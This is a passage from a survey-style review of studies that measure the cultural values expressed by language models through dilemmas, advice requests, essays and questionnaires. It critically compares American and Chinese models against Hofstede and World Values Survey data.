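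## Dilemmas, advice and free writing as tests

Karinshak and colleagues and Kabir and colleagues took their open questions from existing surveys or modelled them on survey questions. Other researchers start from situations in which people might consult a model. Their tests differ mainly in how much freedom they give the model, which may pick one of two actions, advise a user on a personal problem or write an essay. More freedom brings a test closer to normal use but makes the answers harder to score.

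### Choosing between two actions

*CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,953 two-option scenarios covering seven areas of life, such as family, work and wellness. Dierking and colleagues later used these scenarios for training, and *GYROval* is modelled on them. The researchers had GPT-4 write each question from a dimension, a topic and a set of rules, with one option for each end of the dimension. Students from the research group then checked that the situations were realistic and the two options clearly different.

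Each model answers every question in six versions. It picks A or B, repeats its preferred option word for word, or answers yes or no when asked whether it prefers one option to the other, and it does each of these with the options in both orders. The score is the weighted share of answers that favour the high end of the dimension:

score = sum over the six versions of (weight of the version × share of runs choosing the high end)

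A style of question gets more weight if reversing the options changes the model's answers less often. This reduces the effect of option order, but it also means that different models take different tests. Qwen's score came almost entirely (99.9%) from questions that asked it to pick A or B, while 99.5% of Baichuan-13B's came from questions that asked it to repeat an option. Some of the difference between their scores could therefore come from the question format.

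The results cover 17 models from November 2023, so they are mainly of historical interest. Most of the models leaned towards low power distance, low masculinity, long-term orientation and indulgence. GPT-4 chose the high end 24% of the time for power distance, 56% for individualism, 40% for uncertainty avoidance, 32% for masculinity, 77% for long-term orientation and 67% for indulgence. Some of these leanings may come from how GPT-4 phrased the options, since it is hard to make "obey without asking" sound as attractive as "discuss it together".

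GPT-4's answers also depended on the topic: it chose the cautious option in 27% of questions about family but 59% of those about wellness. *Repertoires, Not Scores* argues that such variation can be a sign of cultural competence, because people also apply different values in different settings. It proposes dividing how much a model's answers shift between meaningful contexts by how much they shift between trivial rewordings. If the answers move by 30 points between family and health but by only 5 between paraphrases, the ratio is 6, and the variation is unlikely to be noise. If they move by 30 points in both cases, the topic probably explains little of the variation.

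Wang and colleagues also compared the models with countries by dividing the countries' Hofstede scores by 100. By this measure, GPT-3.5 was most similar to the United States whether they asked in English, German or Chinese. But the United States' power distance score of 40 doesn't mean that 40% of Americans would choose the hierarchical option, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

Perhaps the paper's most useful result comes from a small check at the end, in which the researchers gave GPT-4 ten questions from each dimension without the options. In five sixths of the answers, GPT-4 discussed both sides and preferred neither. Neutral answers were rare under forced choice. So a figure like 77% for long-term orientation shows only which way GPT-4 leaned when it had to choose.

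*D2VBench* (2026) combines multiple-choice and open-ended questions about 10,000 everyday dilemmas. All of them are in Chinese, and according to the paper, they can't show how models' values differ across cultures.

### Asking for advice

In 2024, Kharchenko and colleagues tested models with requests for advice related to five of Hofstede's dimensions. This was closer to normal use, although the models still had to choose a side. The study used personas from 36 countries and, separately, the languages associated with those countries. The models could tell the two sides of a value apart and recognised that countries differ, but they didn't consistently apply a country's values in their advice. For example, a model may correctly identify "compete" as the achievement-oriented answer to the quarrel over toys and still give that answer to a parent in a country where most people would prefer negotiation.

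Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, each ending in "What should I do?". The models answered as themselves and in their own words. The supposed users came from ten countries. For nine of these, each dilemma appeared in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, it appeared only in English with no country named. The three models gave 840 answers in total.

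In one dilemma, a woman who married six months ago has a career she worked hard to build. Her husband, with the support of both families, expects her to give up her job and look after the household. She doesn't want to. Two model judges, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, score the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the study averages their scores. It then subtracts a value for the user's country, taken from a World Values Survey (WVS) question that is meant to cover the same subject:

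gap = average score of the two judges − survey value of the country

In the paper's example, advice to an Indian user scores 3.9 and India's survey value is 2.08, so the gap is 1.82. But 2.08 is India's average over all five survey questions in the study. The appendix gives India 1.00 for the question in this example, which would make the gap 2.90.

The average gap across all answers was 0.76, with 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. Nigeria had the largest gap, at 1.85. Only Japan had a negative gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata takes as evidence that the models rely on an outdated image of a group-oriented Japan. The topics with the largest gaps were the woman's career (1.85) and an arranged marriage (about 1.8). In a dilemma about contradicting a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey values (−0.26).

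The effect of language was small and inconsistent across models. When the prompt named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's difference wasn't significant. Google Translate produced the translations, so these differences may reflect wording more than culture.

### Problems with the survey values

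The survey values are the weakest part of this study. According to the paper, they show where each country's average answer falls between the lowest and highest possible answers. But on the question labelled "authority", China has exactly 1.00 and Mexico exactly 5.00. Japan has 5.00 on two questions, and each of the five questions has at least one country at exactly 1.00 or 5.00. The paper explains that these countries' averages lie at the end of the answer scale, but then every participant in Mexico would have had to give the same extreme answer to the "authority" question.

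More likely, the calculation rescaled the values so that the lowest country got 1 and the highest got 5. On some questions, the study's countries include only one of these two scores, so the calculation may have included countries outside the study.

Stretching the country averages to fill the whole scale exaggerates differences. Suppose the averages on a four-point question run from 1.5 to 3.1. If the ends of the answer scale are converted to 1 and 5, the lowest country gets 1.67 and the highest 3.80. After stretching, they get 1 and 5. If a model gives users in both countries advice that scores 3.7, the correct gaps between the advice and the country values are 2.03 and −0.10, but the stretched ones are 2.70 and −1.30. The model now appears to have a strong individualist bias in one country and a strong collectivist bias in the other.

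This could explain Japan's result. The survey value is 5.00 in four of the ten Japanese dilemmas, and the judges can't score the advice above 5, so in those four the advice can only match the survey or look too collectivist. If the correct value for them were 4, Japan's average gap would shrink from −0.43 to −0.03. Jeripity Venkata reports that the reversal remains without the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, but that calculation still includes two of the four dilemmas with a value of 5.00.

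The survey questions also look mislabelled. On the question labelled "divorce", Germans come out slightly less accepting than Indians, and Americans about the same as Chinese people. The paper uses question 45 for divorce, but in the official questionnaire for that wave of the WVS, that question is about greater respect for authority. It uses question 71 to measure deference to authority and question 75 to measure gender roles, but these are about confidence in the government and confidence in universities. If the study used the official numbering, many of the gaps are between advice about marriage or work and survey answers on an unrelated subject.

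Adding the survey values back to the published gaps gives the judges' average scores, which are about 4.2 for German users, 3.9 for Nigerian, 3.7 for Japanese and 3.0 for Indian users, on a scale where 3 means balanced. The advice to Indian users was therefore balanced on average, although the paper counts India among the clearest examples of individualist bias.

The high score for Nigeria may be due to the language of the prompts. The local language there was English, so a third of the Nigerian answers were responses to an English prompt that named no country and gave no other sign that the user was Nigerian.

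### Problems with the judges

The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.575. Averaging their scores therefore gives a reliability of about 0.73, which is enough to compare averages over many answers but too low to rely on for a single answer. The correlation also doesn't measure whether one judge scores higher than the other. DeepSeek-V3's average was about 4.0 and the average of both judges was about 3.8, so Llama's must have been about 3.6. With only one judge, the overall gap would have been roughly 0.95 or 0.55, depending on which one.

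The judges' instructions state the user's country but leave out the dilemma. A judge might therefore call the same advice strongly individualist for a Nigerian and balanced for an American. This is easy to test with the study's published data, because some Nigerian and American prompts were identical and the models' answers to them should be nearly identical too. If the judges scored these answers differently, the country's name must have influenced the scores.

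The study's scoring of individualism is also open to question. The woman says she doesn't want to give up her career. In another dilemma, a user has had severe anxiety for almost a year and writes, "I genuinely need help." A doctor recommends a therapist, but the family is against it. A model that follows medical advice and takes the user's wishes seriously will score high on individualism, although a considerate Nigerian aunt might give the same advice. People who ask such questions have often already begun to doubt what their families expect, so their country's average is a poor guide to the advice they want.

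The comparison between the three models is more solid, because all of them received the same prompts and their scores were compared with the same survey values. By these judges' standards, Gemini's advice was nearly half a point less individualist than the other two's. The study is also decent evidence that advice from all three models supports personal choice on average. But the 0.76 figure shouldn't be used to measure how far models are from the people of these countries.

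### Comparing models' essays with people's

*Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents DOVE, a method that compares texts written by models with texts by people from the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, and uses no survey questions. The human texts are 15,213 blog posts, essays and similar documents on 824 topics, such as what makes a good romantic partner.

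DOVE compares the texts on a list of values. To build the list, a language model extracts phrases from each document, such as "values appreciating small everyday wonders", and software groups similar phrases under a common name. Another model then tries to reconstruct the documents from these names alone. The software splits broad values into narrower ones if the reconstructions are poor, and it merges values that seldom occur. For example, it merged "Filial Respect" and "Filial Piety" into "Filial Devotion". In the version the paper illustrates, this process reduced the list from 1,309 values to 213.

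Each text then gets weights that show how strongly it expresses each value. One author wrote about getting up at eleven, not believing in God and thinking that everyone should believe what they want. The text got 0.29 for personal freedom, 0.24 for embracing uncertainty, 0.15 for "time autonomy" and 0.12 for open-mindedness. The score for time autonomy looks like a mistake, since none of the phrases the model extracted from this text concerned time.

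Finally, DOVE averages the weights over all the texts and calculates how much it would take to turn the model's weights into those of a country. Moving weight between two values costs little if they have similar meanings or often occur in the same human texts. Moving it from filial devotion to personal autonomy would cost much more. The method can also leave some weight unmatched, at a penalty. The total cost is the distance, and

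alignment score = 10 × (0.1 − distance)

so a model whose texts express exactly the same mix of values as a country's gets a score of 1.

The paper compares a Korean author's text on what makes a good partner with one by DeepSeek-V3.1. The Korean author recommends a man who keeps improving himself, puts his family's happiness first and isn't obsessed with drinking with friends. DeepSeek's text is about listening for feelings and respecting a partner's autonomy. A forced choice between "family" and "independence" would miss most of this difference.

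It is less clear how well the scores measure cultural values. When the researchers steered a model towards a culture, its DOVE score for that culture rose by 5.6%, while a score based on the WVS barely changed (0.08%). This is a sensible test, and DOVE did better on it than the five other methods. But the average correlation between DOVE's scores and those of the other methods was only 0.06. The researchers call this acceptable because most of the others agreed even less, but it could also mean that none of the methods measures the same thing as DOVE.

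They also checked whether the scores predict how well models detect offensive content in each culture. The average correlation was 0.32 for DOVE, 0.24 for CDEval and 0.16 for the WVS. With only 12 models, a single correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the advantage over CDEval could easily be due to chance. Detecting insults in Korean also depends on how well a model knows Korean, whatever values it expresses in its essays.

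Another difficulty is that the human texts include Stack Exchange posts from the United States, Zhihu answers from China and petitions from South Korea, and people write differently on each kind of site. Also, only the models wrote in response to a prompt. A language model inferred topics from the human texts, and the tested models then wrote about those topics. A blogger complaining about a husband and an assistant composing an essay on marriage would probably express different values even if they shared a culture. One check would be to compare texts from two websites in the same country. If the distance between them is nearly as large as the distance between countries, DOVE is mainly measuring style and setting.

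### Asking people about the same situations

Yao and colleagues asked people to respond to the kinds of situations that users bring to models. Software first selected questions that people plausibly ask and that involve a real conflict of values. Participants then chose the ones they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere. For each question, they ranked the relevant values, wrote an answer and listed responses they would find inappropriate. The study collected more than 6,000 answers.

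These data show why one score per person or country isn't enough. In questions about law and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.20 against 0.15). In questions about personal life choices, they gave self-direction much more weight than conformity (0.36 against 0.12). A model that recommends following the rules in the first case and following one's own wishes in the second could therefore match these participants quite well.

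The answers also show how hard it is to infer values from a text. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean was concerned with accuracy and the Chinese participant with public safety and social order. A judge who scored only their conclusions would have treated them as having the same values.

Even the full text often leaves a writer's priorities unclear. A model judge found 95% of the answers consistent with the values their writers had selected, and still found 85% consistent when the researchers swapped each writer's two most important values. Only 35% of the answers clearly reflected the original order of priorities, compared with 13% for the swapped order. So a judge can usually tell which values matter to a writer but often can't tell which one matters most. This seriously limits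 individualism scores, because almost everybody cares about both their family and their own life, and countries differ in which one people put first.

The dataset is valuable because people and models can answer the same questions in the same form. But all the participants came from Asian countries, so the dataset can't show whether a model's answers are closer to those of Americans or Koreans. The participants also picked questions on which they expected cultures to differ, so the differences between countries are probably larger than in an ordinary sample of chatbot requests.

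### Counting the countries a model mentions

Some open-ended tests are about culture but not about values. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked models open questions about cultural topics and looked at which countries appeared in the answers. Contrary to what earlier work on cultural bias would suggest, the models had a clear preference for certain countries, including Japan. Answers in widely used languages such as English covered a wider range of countries and were less likely to focus on those where the language is official. The first clear signs of the preference appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, not during pre-training.

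In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for short texts about everyday scenes, such as a person from China having dinner. Software picked out the dishes, books or songs in each text and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that often lists their origins. One measure was the share of these items that belong to the country in the prompt. If a text about a Chinese dinner mentions Peking duck and lasagne, the share is one half. The study covered seven models, 13 languages and 19 countries or regions. The models tended to show more cultural awareness in English.

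This kind of scoring is much more objective than rating a text for individualism, since people can agree fairly easily on where Peking duck comes from. But a model can describe the dish accurately and still write an individualist story, in which, for example, the diner tells her grandmother that she will marry whomever she likes. A preference for Japanese examples also doesn't mean that a model has Japanese values, since it may only have learned that Japanese festivals and food make popular examples. The findings of Fernandez de Landa and colleagues therefore don't contradict the studies in which models' survey answers looked Western.

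### The costs of free text

*Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues that free answers are worth the extra work in simulations of human opinion because they can reveal differences of opinion, minority views and people's reasoning, which a fixed list of options hides. This seems right for people. With models, free text only helps if the answers vary, since an open question can't reveal a minority view that the model never expresses. Yao and colleagues found that models imitating people from different demographic groups varied less than the real groups did.

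Free text also has to be scored, and using models as judges causes the same kinds of problems here as in LLM-GLOBE and the study by Kabir and colleagues. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), the four models under study also labelled the statements used to compare them. At a minimum, researchers should have people from each country score a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

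Comparing models with people is difficult because few studies have human answers in the same format. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 625 scenarios and compared the results with WVS answers from about 95,000 people, converting both into Schwartz's ten values. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. The researchers conclude that models have a narrow set of values unlike those of any human population.

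About 92% of the squared distance came from a shift in the models' average position. The average would also shift if people responded to the scenarios differently from how they answer surveys. Giving the same scenarios to a few hundred people would show how much of the distance remains.

The most basic problem is how to score balanced answers, which made up most of GPT-4's free text in the check by Wang and colleagues. A judge will probably give such an answer a 3 on a scale from collectivist to individualist, but might also give a 3 to firm advice that the woman should keep her job but move in with her husband's parents. An average of 3 over many answers can also mean that a model told half the users to obey their families and the other half to ignore them. Researchers could distinguish these cases by having the judge record whether an answer takes a side before asking which side it takes,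 and reporting both results.

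## Which models are tested, and what Chinese models add

Most of the early evidence that language models give Western answers by default came from American models. Karinshak and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most studies using Hofstede's dimensions had "only investigated Western LLMs". Testing models from other countries could show whether the Western default comes from the choices of a few American companies or appears in any model that learns mostly from the web.

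### Counting the models

Kabir and colleagues list 23 studies, mostly from 2023 and 2024, that gave models questions from Hofstede or the World Values Survey (WVS). They name the tested models for 22 of these studies. The table shows how many of the 22 included at least one model from each kind of developer.

| Developer | All 22 studies | The 6 Hofstede studies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 6 |
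| BigScience, an international project (BLOOM, mT0) | 4 | 0 |
| France (Mistral) | 3 | 0 |
| Canada (Cohere) | 2 | 1 |
| China (Qwen) | 2 | 0 |
| Germany (SBERT) | 1 | 0 |
| AceGPT, an Arabic model built on Llama 2 | 1 | 0 |

The complaint was correct, and the range of models was even narrower than "Western" suggests. Nineteen of the 22 studies used a model from one company, OpenAI.

The list includes the model that Masoud and colleagues tested simply as Llama 2, although their version had further training in Chinese. It also omits CDEval, in which Wang and colleagues tested Chinese models such as Qwen and Baichuan in November 2023, a year before the complaint. Chinese models have become common in this research since 2025, and Kabir and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 themselves. The complaint still applies to models from almost every other country.

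Nobody seems to have asked researchers why they chose their models, but a few reasons are fairly clear. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* that the best models came almost exclusively from the United States until DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Most of the listed studies are older than that. Karinshak and colleagues picked Chinese models because these were more capable than other models not based on English.

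Language is another obstacle. Karinshak and colleagues worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing and had two native speakers check their Chinese prompts. Vlad-Andrei Negru and colleagues, who work in Romania and the United States, used Google Translate for *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, and no Chinese speaker checked the result. They also tested only two models per country because the study already needed about 100,000 requests. Luther and Brown dropped Gemini because it kept giving unrelated answers.

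### DeepSeek on Hofstede's questionnaire

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* compares two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, with four from OpenAI: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Each model answered VSM 2013 in English and in Chinese, and in each language it answered as an average person, an average American and an average Chinese person. This produced 36 sets of answers and 17,280 individual responses.

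Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six of their sets, while the OpenAI models were closer to China in 10 of their 24. GPT-4.1 produced the set closest to China (89 points away) when asked in Chinese with no country named. DeepSeek-V3 produced the set closest to the United States (63 points away) when asked in Chinese to answer as a Chinese person.

That last result is so odd that it is better evidence about the method than about DeepSeek. The total distances depend on the constants in Hofstede's formulas, and scores near the middle of the scales are closer to those of the United States than to those of China. DeepSeek-V3 also changed some of its answers very little. Its uncertainty avoidance score was 57.5 in all six sets, whichever language or country the prompt used.

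Subtracting one model's score from another's removes the constants. If models reflect the culture of their country of origin, DeepSeek's models should differ from OpenAI's in the same direction as China differs from the United States. The table makes this comparison using the average scores of the two DeepSeek models and the four OpenAI models on prompts that named no country.

| Dimension | People: China minus US | DeepSeek minus OpenAI, English | DeepSeek minus OpenAI, Chinese |
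|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 40 | 5.8 | −7.4 |
| Individualism | −71 | 31.1 | 15.8 |
| Masculinity | 4 | −12.7 | −16.2 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −16 | 17.8 | 15.0 |
| Long-term orientation | 61 | −16.2 | 17.2 |
| Indulgence | −44 | 15.4 | 0.5 |

In each language, only one of the six differences has the expected direction, and DeepSeek scores as more individualist than the American models. These results give no sign that DeepSeek has Chinese values. They also don't show that it is more American than GPT, because scores vary widely among OpenAI's own models. Asked in Chinese, GPT-4 scored 0 for power distance and GPT-4.1 scored 93.

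### Twenty models and two surveys

Haslett and colleagues ran a larger comparison that avoids Hofstede's formulas. They gave ten American and ten Chinese models a 36-item questionnaire about moral values such as loyalty, purity and equality, and 19 WVS questions about whether actions like divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. They compared the answers with those of about a thousand people for the first survey and five thousand for the second, roughly half American and half Chinese. The researchers standardised each respondent's ratings so that a general habit of rating high or low couldn't affect the result. Similarity could range from −1 (opposite priorities) to 1 (the same priorities).

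All the models answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the WVS questions, the American models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by about 0.315, compared with about 0.285 for the Chinese models, so a model's origin made only a tiny difference. On the moral questionnaire, it made no significant difference. Matching the prompt's language or the assigned nationality to the participants' country increased similarity slightly more, by about 0.04 each on the WVS questions.

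On the moral questionnaire, the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Perhaps the Chinese participants disagreed more among themselves, in which case almost any set of answers would look American. But Haslett and colleagues found that the tilt towards Americans was much stronger for every one of the 20 models than for the Chinese average, so such disagreement can't fully explain the models' tilt.

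The choice of WVS questions is a bigger limitation. All 19 ask what is justifiable, and models tend to give liberal answers to such questions regardless of where they were developed. Five models, including GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, refused to answer some of the questions every time, so the comparison of default WVS answers excludes these models. Two groups of people are also too few to distinguish American answers from Western ones in general.

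### Debate statements and a misleading filter

Negru and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed. They took 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 to list arguments for and against each one, then say whether they agreed. They scored each answer from −2 to 2 on each relevant Hofstede dimension. For example, agreeing to ban unpaid internships counted towards low power distance.

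Their main chart shows the American and Chinese models differing in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions. But it includes only the statements that the two groups of models answered differently. If the groups agreed on 90 statements out of 100, a chart of the other ten would still show two sharply different cultures. This filter makes the size of the differences meaningless, but it doesn't determine which group scores higher, so the matching directions are still some evidence.

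The paper also gives each model's average over all the relevant statements. The next table adds up the differences between each pair of models across the six dimensions. As in the main chart, it uses English answers for the American models and Chinese answers for the Chinese ones.

| Pair of models | Total difference |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 | 2.39 |
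| GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 2.40 |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 | 2.88 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 | 2.91 |

The two most similar pairs each consist of an American and a Chinese model. On long-term orientation in English, Llama and DeepSeek both scored 1.09, while GPT and Qwen both scored 0.18. The averages of each country's two models still differ in the expected direction on five dimensions and are practically tied on uncertainty avoidance. But these differences are at most 0.23 points, and on every dimension the two American models differed more from each other than the country averages did.

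Negru and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek often didn't fit. They suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen may capture different but equally valid sides of Chinese culture, with low power distance reflecting socialist equality and high power distance reflecting Confucian respect for authority. That may be true of China, but if both high and low scores count as Chinese, no score could count against the claim. They also suggest that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind, which can be tested.

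The labels are also a problem, because the same four models decided which dimension each statement belongs to and what agreeing with it means. Human annotators accepted about 95% of the sampled decisions about relevance, but their scores for what agreement means differed from one another by up to 1.2 points on average. The annotators came from the United States, the European Union and Eastern Europe, so the check included no Chinese perspective. Some labels are also doubtful. For example, wanting Britain to stay in the EU rather than accept a hard Brexit counts as uncertainty avoidance, although it probably depends more on a person's politics.

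### Does the language matter more than the developer?

If switching the prompt from English to Chinese changes a Chinese and an American model's answers in the same way, the language probably matters more than the developer. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) reported this pattern for GPT and Baidu's ERNIE, using psychological tests instead of Hofstede's questionnaire. The models rated statements about loyalty to a group, chose overlapping circles to represent relationships, and judged whether someone's behaviour was due to personality or circumstances.

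Both models put more weight on the group and on circumstances in Chinese than in English. The difference also affected advice. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT preferred an insurance slogan about "your future" when asked in English and one about "your family's future" when asked in Chinese.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that the study had used only two models and between 4 and 12 items per task. They tested four American and four Chinese models, with 30 to 60 items in each of their four main experiments. Neither the language nor the models' origin had an overall effect in any of these experiments, although the language affected individual models on some tasks.

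This is a serious challenge but not an exact replication. Lu and colleagues hadn't released their items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones and also asked the models to give reasons. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction makes English answers more Chinese, so it could easily have hidden an effect of language. In the one task that reused the original pictures, ERNIE's answers differed between languages, as Lu and colleagues had found. The safest reading is that prompt language can shift some models on some tasks, which fits the mixed results from Hofstede's questionnaire.

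In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested American and Chinese models in both English and Chinese on eight tasks, with 100 runs per condition. They used GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 for text, and separate image generators from OpenAI and Baidu for pictures. They summarise 18 measures for which earlier psychology research predicts how Americans and East Asians differ. The difference between the American and Chinese models matched the prediction on 7 measures, contradicted it on 9 and was absent on 2. The difference between English and Chinese prompts matched it on 8, contradicted it on 7 and was absent on 3, so neither comparison matched the predictions much more often than chance would.

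Some of the mismatches may have nothing to do with values. For example, people in East Asia tend to draw landscapes with more objects, but OpenAI's image generator added more objects than Baidu's. This difference seems more likely to come from how the generators were designed than from cultural values.

### Studies that do find national differences

*AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-3.5 and 4 with ErnieBot-3.5 and 4 on established psychological scales and found that they largely reflected the norms, values and thinking styles of the culture behind their training data. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a four-page workshop paper, reports a starker contrast, with Western models prioritising autonomy and Chinese models prioritising harmony. In LLM-GLOBE, the Chinese models'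 open-ended answers also expressed more loyalty to family and group.

The disagreement is more likely to come from the choice of questions than from the age of the models. Age could matter because Tan and colleagues and Karinshak and colleagues both tested ERNIE 3.5 and 4, and Chinese developers may since have moved closer to their American competitors. But Haslett and colleagues included older Chinese models such as Baichuan2 and Yi-34B, and these also answered more like Americans. In LLM-GLOBE, language is another likely reason, because only the Chinese models answered in Chinese, so an effect of the language would look like an effect of the developer.

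Tan and colleagues also studied whether people work better with a model that matches their culture, which few others in this literature have done. In an experiment, people whose background matched the model's produced more useful solutions to creative tasks, but not more novel ones. The benefit appeared for local tasks but not global ones. The researchers attribute the benefit to "flow", or absorption in the work. They found the same results in a field study based on reports from supervisors and their subordinates.

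Chinese models may be more useful for tasks about China because they know more about the country, even if their values contribute little. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) found that Chinese models generally beat American ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions about Chinese history, literature and poetry. One could test whether knowledge or values explains the advantage by giving the American models the missing local facts and seeing whether the advantage disappears.

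### Text, training and regulation

Lu and colleagues attribute cultural tendencies mainly to the training text. This could explain why Chinese and American models are so similar, since developers in both countries can train on much of the same web text. They can also train on text generated by other companies' models, which would spread one model's tendencies to another. None of these studies tested for that effect.

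A government can also influence models developed abroad through their training text. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, neither of them from a Chinese developer, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. State control of the media affects what Chinese text is available for models to learn from.

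China also regulates models directly. Haslett and colleagues note that a 2023 rule requires Chinese models to embed socialist values. The surveys are badly suited to detecting whether this changes the models' answers. The WVS has no Chinese answers to some of its questions about security and political regimes, so researchers who need a Chinese benchmark have to leave those questions out. Regulation could strongly affect how a model discusses the government but barely change its answers about divorce.

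The evidence that models differ is better on political subjects. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, describes a study in which models tended to share the ideology of the companies and countries that built them. This doesn't contradict Haslett and colleagues, because a Chinese model could follow its government's line on politics and still sound like an American assistant when a user asks about a career or a marriage.

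Post-training may explain that assistant style. In Hu and colleagues' emotional tasks, the models often answered as a relentlessly positive helper, with almost no variation between runs, which the researchers attribute to training on human feedback. Companies in both countries want a polite and helpful product, so their models may give similar answers without anyone deliberately copying American values. Negru and colleagues also consider post-training the most plausible source of cultural values, but they use it to explain differences between countries. Kan and colleagues think pre-training and human feedback both contribute.

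All of this is inferred from finished models. Shared pre-training text and similar post-training seem the best explanation for the resemblance between American and Chinese models, and decisions by individual companies probably explain more of the remaining differences than nationality does. A direct test would post-train two copies of the same pre-trained model, one with an American company's usual methods and the other with a Chinese company's. If the copies then differed as much as the companies' own products do, pre-training text couldn't be the main cause of the difference.

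### Models from other countries

Comparing two countries can't separate these explanations, because American and Chinese developers differ in language, law, customers and training text all at once. Haslett and colleagues tested ten American models, but that doesn't help much because the models come from only four companies, and models from one company are likely to share data and methods.

Models from other countries would help, but there is little evidence about them. Mistral Large is the only European model in Luther and Brown's study, and its default answers weren't close to those of any of the six countries, including France. Asking it to play a French person didn't bring its answers close to France's either. In *GYROval*, the Russian model T-Lite's rank changed so much between roles that it is hard to say what its values are. Luther and Brown also mention attempts to build models for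 Sweden and Japan, which they say had limited results.

AlKhamissi and colleagues included the Arabic model AceGPT in their comparison with survey participants from Egypt and the United States. The political study that Dolan describes found a distinct pattern in models from Arabic-speaking countries. AceGPT started as an American model, as many national models do. A researcher who finds American values in such a model can't tell whether the local training failed to change them or wasn't intended to.

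None of the studies that Kabir and colleagues list includes a model developed in India, South Korea or an African country. Dawson and colleagues examined the cultures of Malayalam speakers in India and Yoruba speakers in West Africa, but they tested only two American models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 7B, which captured those cultures poorly.
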